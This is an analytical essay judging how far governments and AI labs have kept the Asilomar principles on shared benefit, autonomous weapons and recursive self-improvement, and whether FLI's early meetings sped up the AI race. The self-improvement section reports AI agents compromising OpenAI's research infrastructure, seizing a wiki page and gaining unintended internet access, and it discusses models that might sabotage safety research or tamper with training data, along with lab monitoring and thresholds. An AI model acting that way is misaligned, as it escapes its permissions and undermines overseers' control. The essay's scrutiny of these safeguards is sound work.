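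Even a leading country that sincerely meant to share superintelligence would find it hard to convince its rivals. In 1946 the United States, which had the world's only atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but it would have given up its bombs only once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their monopoly in the meantime. A promise to share superintelligence later would meet the same objection. The promise would be more believable if the leading country accepted some limits now, such as foreign inspectors in its data centres or a treaty that fixed other countries' share of the gains.

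### Verdicts on principle 23

The requirement to serve widely shared ethical ideals is untestable because the principle does not specify which ideals count. Grok's consulting of its owner's opinions was a bad sign, but it was brief and involved an ordinary chatbot.

The requirement to benefit all humanity also can't be tested yet. Almost every lab and government says it intends to do this, but none has made a binding commitment to share what a superintelligence would produce or announced a plan to keep the gains from everyone else.

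Since January 2025, the official aim of the United States has been national dominance in AI, which violates the principle that superintelligence should not be developed for the benefit of one state. The incident channel and the promised exchange of testing methods make that policy less dangerous but don't change its aim. China's commitment to the principle can't be tested, because it is offering to share while it is still behind.

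AI companies have partly kept to the principle that superintelligence should not be developed for the benefit of one organization. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave some power over the company to a body that is supposed to put the public first, but Google rejected a board on which outsiders would have held the deciding votes.

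## Avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary. In the same week, diplomats in Geneva considered whether to negotiate binding rules on weapons that can attack without a human decision, but they finished on 21 November without agreeing to do so.

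Whether anyone has followed Asilomar principle 18, AI Arms Race, depends partly on what "arms race" and "lethal autonomous weapon" mean.

### What the words cover

An arms race is, strictly, a contest in which rivals acquire weapons in response to each other, though the term is also used loosely when many countries are developing the same kind of weapon. Toby Walsh told the Future of Life Institute in 2017 that a race was already under way, and gave the American military's experiments with drone swarms as his example. One country's experiments can show that it is developing a weapon, but not that a rival is responding.

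The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* defines a lethal autonomous weapon in the usual way, as one that can attack without a human authorizing each attack. Three kinds of system show that whether a weapon fits this definition depends heavily on the details.

A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until a target appears. It is autonomous if it dives when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description. If an operator watches the video and picks the target, a person has decided on the attack, however long the munition has been circling. A munition that attacks only radar sets would fall outside a definition limited to human targets, although it might well kill the radar's crew.

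Some drones can home in on a target after losing their radio link. If an operator selects a truck and the enemy then jams the signal, the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself. This is not a lethal autonomous weapon, because a person chose the truck. But if the truck disappears behind a building and the drone's software is allowed to choose another, no person has decided on the second attack. Drones with and without this ability could look identical from the outside, which would make it hard for inspectors to verify a ban on those that have it.

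Software that proposes targets to an officer is not a weapon, and the officer approves every strike. This is formally full human control, but an officer who has ten seconds for each name on a long list may approve whatever the software proposes.

The research agenda attached to the Puerto Rico letter anticipated this problem. It discussed keeping a human "in the loop" to approve each action, or "on the loop" to supervise and step in if needed. In *Artificial intelligence research call*, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, quotes the agenda's question about how to define "meaningful human control" over weapons. Governments have still not agreed on a definition.

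### What armies are using

Reports from current wars use the term "autonomous weapons" inconsistently. Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) describes their growing use, particularly as drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) refers to "semi-autonomous drones" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and reports that humans remain in control for now, though very remotely. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claims that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few instances but not widely.

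Most likely, partial autonomy is common and attacks with no human decision are still rare. The reported cases of such attacks are unverified. The people reporting them want a treaty, and a drone's wreckage may not show whether an operator or the software chose the target.

Death tolls do not settle the question either. The UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, but that figure is for drones in general, not just autonomous ones. Even a perfectly enforced ban on autonomous weapons would still allow drones flown by human operators, which can also kill civilians.

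The same caution applies to national programmes. The Associated Press counts the United States and Russia among the leading developers of AI weapons, but this does not show how much autonomy their forces have used. Ukraine was launching its FP-1 long-range attack drones in August 2026, but neither a drone's range nor the absence of a pilot shows who picks its targets. For China and Israel, too, a large drone fleet would be poor evidence of autonomy without some record of how its operators use it.

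Jamming could produce an arms race in the strict sense even if no government planned one. If one army jams its enemy's radio links, the enemy has a reason to build drones that can finish an attack alone. If the enemy then sends more drones than human gunners can track, the first army has a reason to automate its defences.

Most governments regard an arms race in autonomous weapons as a danger rather than an established fact. In November 2025, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a text warning of "the risk of an emerging arms race", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

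### From open letters to UN votes

FLI took up autonomous weapons early, inviting Heather Roff of the University of Denver to speak about them in Puerto Rico in January 2015. It published the open letter on autonomous weapons that Walsh led that July, and the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge in 2018. Researchers and companies could sign both texts, but only governments could make rules for armies.

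Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and produced a "rolling text", which it revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered this text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

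The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions, but they are not binding. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. According to Stop Killer Robots, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross had jointly called for new law that October, and Guterres had asked states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports 152 votes in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024.

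The United Nations names the three countries that voted against the 2024 resolution, and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* lists all 15 that abstained. The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 166 | 164 |
| Against | 3: Belarus, North Korea and Russia | 6: the same three, plus Burundi, Israel and the United States |
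| Abstaining | 15, including China, India, Israel and Ukraine | 7, including China, Poland and Türkiye |

The number of votes in favour hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the opposition became much more important. The United States, which had neither opposed the resolution nor abstained in 2024, voted against it in 2025, as did Israel, which had previously abstained. Ukraine and India moved the other way, at least in that they no longer abstained.

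The 2025 resolution encouraged further exchanges and called on CCW members to work towards completing the experts' text "with a view to future negotiations". A government that votes against the resolution is opposing these modest steps, which fall well short of a ban.

On the same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. Trump's agreement with Xi about keeping humans involved is therefore weak evidence that the American government would accept the same idea in a text that others drafted.

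### The Geneva conference of November 2026

By autumn 2026 the campaign for a treaty had broad support. In September FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross and others, where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations to begin in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported another large majority at the UN that autumn. The Red Cross wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, and Pope Leo XIV had also called for binding rules.

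Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported on 4 September that US and Russian resistance in the expert group had put an agreement on international rules in doubt. The group ended that session with a heavily weakened report.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately delayed it by objecting to the agenda. The United States proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines, while Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules. About 100 countries favoured binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

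Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal changed during the week. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his choice of adjectives is partisan, but he gives the wording in unusual detail:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states wanted to finish within one year.
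2. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark text that is still in dispute. One suggestion replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
3. On Friday afternoon, the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
4. During the night, supporters of a treaty retreated to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
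5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft told states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding.
6. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference adopted this last version, with a deadline of 2028. The members have agreed to write a text, but not that it will contain prohibitions or have legal force. They must agree on the text by consensus and then decide at a later meeting whether to adopt it as a binding protocol, so a government that dislikes it will have two chances to block it.

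Løvold blames Russia and the United States equally in his headline, but his account of the last night mentions only Russian objections. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The American contribution came earlier, in the expert group and in the proposal for optional guidelines. Russia's position was so firm by the end that nobody can tell whether the United States would have blocked the 2 a.m. draft on its own.

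Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it more pessimistically. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC 2026). Max Tegmark of FLI complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

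Tegmark is right about the lack of commitment, though the new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. The experts had been working on elements of an instrument since 2023, and states are now supposed to produce the instrument itself. One diplomat defended the mandate on similar grounds, saying that a protocol "at least" remained possible and that the timetable was short.

Løvold expects countries that want a treaty to pursue it outside the CCW, in a forum where Russia would have no veto. The Ottawa Treaty on landmines is an encouraging precedent if Patrick Lin was right that it restrained even the United States. But when the General Assembly discussed that treaty in December 2025, several countries that had joined it were reportedly planning to leave. Countries may abandon such a norm when they expect to fight a war.

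### The case for autonomy

One argument against a ban is that software might make fewer mistakes than frightened or exhausted soldiers. Suppose human operators wrongly attack civilians in 10 out of 100 strikes, and an autonomous system does so in 5. An army that insisted on human decisions would then kill twice as many civilians by mistake.

In 2017 Walsh expected armies to field what he called "stupid AI", which could not tell combatants from civilians and which enemies could hack. AI has become much better at recognizing images since then, which weakens his objection. The objection still has some force, because the comparison of 10 with 5 has to hold on a battlefield as well as on a test range, and on a battlefield fighters hide among civilians, wounded soldiers try to surrender and the enemy works hard to deceive the software.

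Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, has a different objection, which does not depend on accuracy. She told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, and that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Anyone who accepts this would still reject the system that makes half as many mistakes. People who care mainly about the number of deaths will find that very hard to accept, and battlefield tests could not settle the disagreement.

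Hinds's second argument is that the law of war holds commanders responsible for the force they use, and nobody can put a machine on trial. The argument is strongest for a weapon that searches a town for six hours, because the commander who launched it could not have known whom it would attack, and much weaker for one that operates for ten minutes over an empty stretch of front. It therefore supports limits on how long, where and against what a weapon may operate more than it supports a ban on all autonomy.

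The other main argument for autonomy is that armies need it for defence. A human cannot aim at fifty incoming drones at once, and an army cannot steer its own drones when its radio links fail. The number of incoming drones is a good reason to automate air defence, but principle 18 does not restrict shooting down drones and missiles, because the targets are not human. The loss of radio links is a harder problem. Often the operator can choose a target before the link fails, and the drone needs only enough autonomy to reach it. But where jamming begins long before any target is in view, an army that forbids its drones to choose targets will have to do without them, and a country fighting for survival may refuse to.

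Any advantage from giving drones that choice might not last long. Anna Hehir of FLI told NPR that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are easy for criminals and other private groups to buy or build. Armies that develop them may soon face cheap copies. This strengthens the case for restraint but also makes a treaty harder to enforce, because criminals do not sign treaties and small workshops are easy to hide.

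### What companies promised

Technology companies can avoid contributing to an arms race by refusing to supply technology for military use. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that when DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google, they insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes.

Company rules of this kind have not lasted well. OpenAI changed its rule on military use in 2024, and Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Companies can change these rules without anyone else's approval because they set the rules themselves.

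Google DeepMind's signature on the 2018 pledge still stands after Google's policy change, because the pledge is a separate promise to the public. The change does not break the pledge either, since a company can drop a policy against weapons without building any. The pledge's promise not to "support" autonomous weapons is harder to apply. A company that sells a general-purpose model to a defence ministry may not know whether the ministry uses it to summarize reports or to choose targets, particularly if the work is secret.

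Individual researchers have even less control. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist, supported principle 18 because he did not want techniques he had helped develop to make weapons "even more deadly". But any army can read a published paper, so a researcher who turns down every military contract may still contribute to a weapon.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War showed another weakness of company rules, since a powerful customer can press a company to change them. On 27 February, responding to the department's ultimatum to Anthropic, Tegmark said that people's safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". He wanted lawmakers to write the red lines into law.

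Tegmark's argument holds whichever side was right about the contract. If a company's policy is the only barrier, it disappears when the company gives in or the customer finds a less scrupulous supplier. A law would bind both the department and every supplier. But Congress would have to pass it, and the administration that would have to carry it out argued in November for optional guidelines.

### Verdicts on principle 18

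Russia and the United States have broken the AI Arms Race principle, if "arms race" is used in its looser meaning. Both are developing AI weapons and have resisted binding limits on them, which moves them away from the goal of avoiding a race. Russia voted against the UN resolutions of 2024 and 2025 and had the word "negotiate" removed in Geneva. The United States began opposing the resolutions in 2025. The strict meaning requires countries to buy autonomous weapons because their rivals do, and whether either country is doing this can't be tested without better evidence about their programmes.

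Israel's votes have moved in the same direction, but the autonomy of its weapons is too uncertain for a firm verdict. It is also impossible to test whether the principle has been kept by China, which abstained in both years, or by Ukraine, whose drones may or may not be choosing their own targets. The roughly 100 countries that supported binding rules in Geneva have kept the principle in their diplomacy, which was easy for the many that had no such weapons to give up.

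Outsiders can rarely see what armies do with the models they buy, so they can't test whether AI companies as a group follow the principle. Google is an exception on one point, because it dropped its own pledge on weapons. The 2018 pledge is still the best standard for judging the organizations that signed it.

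## Strict controls on self-improving AI

Principle 22 of the Asilomar AI Principles, Recursive Self-Improvement, allows a lab to build AI that improves itself as long as the lab applies "strict safety and control measures". The principle uses "must" for this requirement, while the principle on autonomous weapons uses "should". Later campaigners went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

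The principle applies only to systems "designed" to improve or copy themselves in a way that "could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". Whether it covers a system therefore depends on what the developer intended and how fast the system could improve or multiply.

### What "designed to" covers

Today's models rarely change themselves, but they help people build the next model, which then helps build the one after that. Most researchers now count this as recursive self-improvement, but the words "designed to" make it hard to tell when the principle starts to apply.

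Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its production software. Some of the code Claude writes trains new models, but Anthropic designed Claude to write code in general, and a shop can use the same model to write billing software. On a strict reading, principle 22 does not cover the model, because the principle applies to systems designed to improve themselves.

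It is harder to decide whether the principle covers an AI that runs training experiments under human direction. A researcher might ask an agent to test whether a new training method reduces a model's errors. The agent writes the code, starts the run and reports the result, and the researcher decides what to try next. Nobody designed the agent to improve itself, but the lab exists to produce better models, and the agent does part of that work. If one human decision were enough to escape the principle, a lab could avoid it by having someone approve the agent's work without reviewing it. A sensible reading would apply the principle once people had too little time or understanding to change the outcome.

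The last case is an automated researcher that chooses the experiments, builds its successor and hands the research over to it. The principle clearly covers this case, even if the system never changes its own parameters.

A general-purpose model could also become able to do all of this even if no one designed it to. A rule based on what a model can do would cover such a model, but principle 22 might not.

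### OpenAI's two targets

In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that he called these goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme.

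OpenAI met the first target. Its paper *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organization. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the organization's people. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

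OpenAI's definition does not specify how often the intern has to succeed, so the target was less demanding than it may sound. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. The intern therefore fits the second case above, an AI that runs experiments under human direction.

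The March 2028 target is closer to the last case. OpenAI still describes a researcher that works "under human supervision", but it also presents the project as progress towards full recursive self-improvement. It would be hard to argue that such a system was not designed for that purpose.

### How much faster research has become

An agent that works three days for every human day makes research less than four times as fast, because AI cannot speed up every part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 50 of them spent on coding. If AI does the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 days, 50 of them spent on other work. That is less than twice as fast as before. Experiments also need computing power, and a lab has a limited amount of it.

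In October 2026 the news site Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

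The following month, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper also links self-improvement to a faster launch schedule.

The two statements are compatible. A lab can release models more often without improving them faster over the year. AI could also be a major factor in keeping progress steady if new ideas are getting harder to find. And Kavukcuoglu was speaking later, in a year when a few weeks can make a difference. Still, the October report is better evidence than the interview remark because only the report contains measurements.

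Anthropic's own estimate falls in between. Benzinga reports that in August the company believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is lower when it predicts better. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

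There is a more ordinary explanation for the change than AI's contribution. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits this account. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

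Catching up probably explains much of the jump, and AI may have contributed to the rest. The next year should help separate the two causes, because a lab can catch up only once. If loss keeps falling this fast through 2027, gw's explanation will look much weaker.

Other evidence suggests that AI is still far from replacing researchers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. It uses the length of the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would need to do them. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

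Principle 22 still applies to the labs, because its second condition requires only that self-improvement "could" become rapid, and the labs treat that as a serious possibility.

### Thresholds and what follows them

The labs' safety frameworks avoid the problem with "designed to", because they depend on what a model can do or how much it has already sped up research. The 2025 versions of three frameworks set these thresholds for automated AI research:

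| Framework | Threshold | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | Protect the model against theft and make a written case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level |
| The same | A model could dramatically accelerate AI progress | Strengthen security further |
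| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "High" | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Meet a high standard of security |
| The same, "Critical" | A model is a superhuman research scientist, or progress runs at five times the 2024 rate for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress | Strengthen security and review the safety case before large-scale internal use |
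| The same | A model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Strengthen security further and carry out the same review |

Much of the right-hand column concerns security against theft. This security is useful because someone who stole an automated researcher could start a dangerous project, but it does not limit what the lab itself does with the system. A lab could guard a model perfectly and still let it design its successor without anyone checking the work. Anthropic's written case, Google's review and OpenAI's halt come closer to the "control measures" in principle 22.

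OpenAI's halt could also come late. At five times the 2024 rate, an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks. If OpenAI relied on the measured speed-up and waited three months to be sure it would last, it could have trained three new generations of models before it stopped. The other test, for a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give earlier warning, but it depends on somebody recognizing such a system.

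The METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post on cybersecurity, notes that models now score too well on Anthropic's best task-based tests for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before.

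Labs can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to mid-July, redefines the threshold for automated research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He worries more about the habit of changing thresholds. If a model technically crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect any leading lab to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would also expect a lab to act on an obvious danger that its rules had missed. He may be right about both, but the lab would then be relying on its own judgement at the time, when the frameworks were supposed to settle the matter in advance.

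The same risk report describes a model called "Model 2" that Anthropic uses only internally. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for the slightly weaker Mythos 5. Model 2 is the sort of system that principle 22 is about, but a safeguard that begins when a model goes on sale would never apply to it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

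Anthropic let METR review two parts of this risk report. The first review, published on 20 October, covered misalignment, the danger that a model might act against its developers' intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

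Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

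This reason matters a great deal for principle 22, which requires controls. A model can be safe under poor controls because it is weak, but that protection disappears as the model improves, and automated research is meant to improve models.

METR had much better access for its second review, which covered the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is supposed to alert the company before the danger becomes serious. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's previous risk report from February, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

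Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. The public record is not reassuring either. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Claude had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

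OpenAI had a more direct warning. On 20 July, it temporarily shut down a training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. These systems helped produce new models, so an undetected fault in them could affect later generations. OpenAI restored the service with tighter restrictions and, as part of its 2026 pause, extended its monitoring. But in early September, Fortune (2026) reported that a different swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it.

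OpenAI's data also show that restricting one model may do little to slow a lab. In the week after the company moved work on Astra into more secure environments in August, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that drop. The restriction was meant to improve security and may have made Astra safer, but the lab's research continued with other models.

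### A shared limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued there that developers should use loss to inform shared safety standards. Labs would adopt common limits, set partly in terms of loss, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". This is close to principle 22, which also uses "must". He welcomed shared measures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss reflects only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.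 A lab could therefore stay below the limit while its models became much better at AI research. Mowshowitz adds that labs prepare their text differently, so comparing their loss figures may not be very informative.

These problems look manageable if loss is one of several measures. The proposal's great advantage is that it would tie faster progress to better control, which principle 22 requires only in general terms.

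### Automating the safety research too

The best argument for building an automated researcher is that it could work on safety. OpenAI writes that such a system could study alignment, protect critical infrastructure and help defend against dangerous AI agents. Few people work on safety, and if AI speeds up everyone else's research but not theirs, safety will fall further behind. Thousands of automated safety researchers might be the only way to keep up, and a lab that refused to build them would give up its most useful tool.

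One objection to this plan is that it requires people to trust the system before they have solved the problem it is supposed to solve. Anthropic's own list of ways a misaligned model could do serious harm includes deliberately doing poor safety research and tampering with the training data of later models, and an automated safety researcher would have opportunities to do both.

Capabilities research may also be easier to automate than safety research. A researcher can train a model and measure whether its loss fell, but has no such test for whether a safety method will work on a system much smarter than any that exists. If AI does best at work that people can check quickly, automation will speed up capabilities research more than safety research and widen the gap between them.

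This reply is more convincing for safety work that is easy to check. If an agent claims to have found a way past a monitor, for example, people can test it. Labs should automate that sort of work as fast as they can. The case is much weaker for asking an AI to certify that its successor is trustworthy, because people may have no independent way to check the certification. OpenAI concedes that it has not yet found a safe route to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. Its argument therefore supports automated safety research under human control better than it supports the last step of letting the system take over the whole process.

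### Verdict on principle 22

AI companies have partly kept the Recursive Self-Improvement principle. They set thresholds for automated research and monitor much of what their agents do. OpenAI has restricted its own training systems, and Anthropic has let METR publish unflattering reviews. But the controls are not strict, because they missed unintended internet access on this scale and a company can redefine its thresholds as its models approach them. METR also called the risk low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and no lab intends to keep them limited.

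No lab has announced a fully automated researcher that builds its successor, so the principle cannot yet be tested on one. OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher by March 2028, which leaves the company about fifteen months to develop controls it admits it does not yet have.

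## Whether the meetings of 2015 to 2017 sped up the race

OpenAI's founders included people who feared what very capable AI might do. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever both signed the Puerto Rico letter in January 2015 and helped launch OpenAI that December. Some critics conclude that FLI helped start the race that participants at its Asilomar conference later warned about.

Their charge has four premises:

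- The meetings convinced powerful people that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near, and that whoever built it first would have enormous power.
- This belief led some of them to found or fund rival labs.
- The rival labs made AI development faster or less safe.
- Without the meetings, the race would have started later or gone better.

The Asilomar meeting did little to speed up the race. OpenAI was already a year old when it took place. Anthropic and xAI came later, but Metz and colleagues trace Anthropic to a dispute inside OpenAI over its deal with Microsoft, and Musk founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI's other leaders. The case that the meetings sped up the race therefore depends mostly on Puerto Rico.

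### What Musk believed before Puerto Rico

Musk is the clearest link between FLI and OpenAI, because he gave money to both within a year. The World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015) mentioned his gift to FLI when it reported OpenAI's launch, and called the new lab "an extension of his long-held feelings" about AI.

Those feelings predated the conference by at least two years. Metz and colleagues describe a lunch in the SpaceX cafeteria in about 2012, at which Musk told Demis Hassabis of DeepMind that he planned to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes a passage that puts the investment at $5 million in 2013 and describes Musk telling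 a 2014 symposium at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". Early in 2014, he had tried to buy DeepMind but lost to Google.

So Musk did not get his views from the Puerto Rico meeting, though it may have strengthened them, since he spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion and promised FLI $10 million at the end. Sam Altman, the other co-chair of OpenAI, apparently did not attend.

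The conference had more effect on researchers. In its review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), FLI claimed that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before Puerto Rico, and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. FLI had an interest in presenting its conference as a turning point, but Scott Alexander's account of Asilomar also describes researchers losing their embarrassment about the subject. These researchers came to think that safety deserved work, which is very different from deciding to build a rival to Google.

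The evidence that warnings about AI encouraged people to build it is stronger for the years before FLI existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. In 2010 Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million in DeepMind and became its first major backers. Hassabis then drew in Musk with a warning about superintelligence. The first premise holds fairly well for this wider circle of people worried about AI, but poorly for FLI's meetings.

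### From Altman's email to OpenAI's launch

Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, proposed the lab to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015. He had wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

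By 24 June Altman planned to start the lab with seven to ten people and a governing board of five, including Musk, Bill Gates and himself. Its mission would be "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman also planned to publish a letter about regulation, but advised waiting until the lab had started. Musk replied that he agreed with all of it.

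The founders therefore planned from the start to be safe and first. They decided to enter the competition before publicly asking for rules to govern it.

These dates undermine a popular story about OpenAI's origins. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk quarrelled with Google's chief executive, Larry Page, at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015. Page said that people would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best one won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life, and Musk later said the insult was "the last straw".

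But Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan in June, so a quarrel in July could not have given him the idea, though it could have made him more determined. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013. If Isaacson is right, Musk had his main grievance against Google well before FLI held its first conference.

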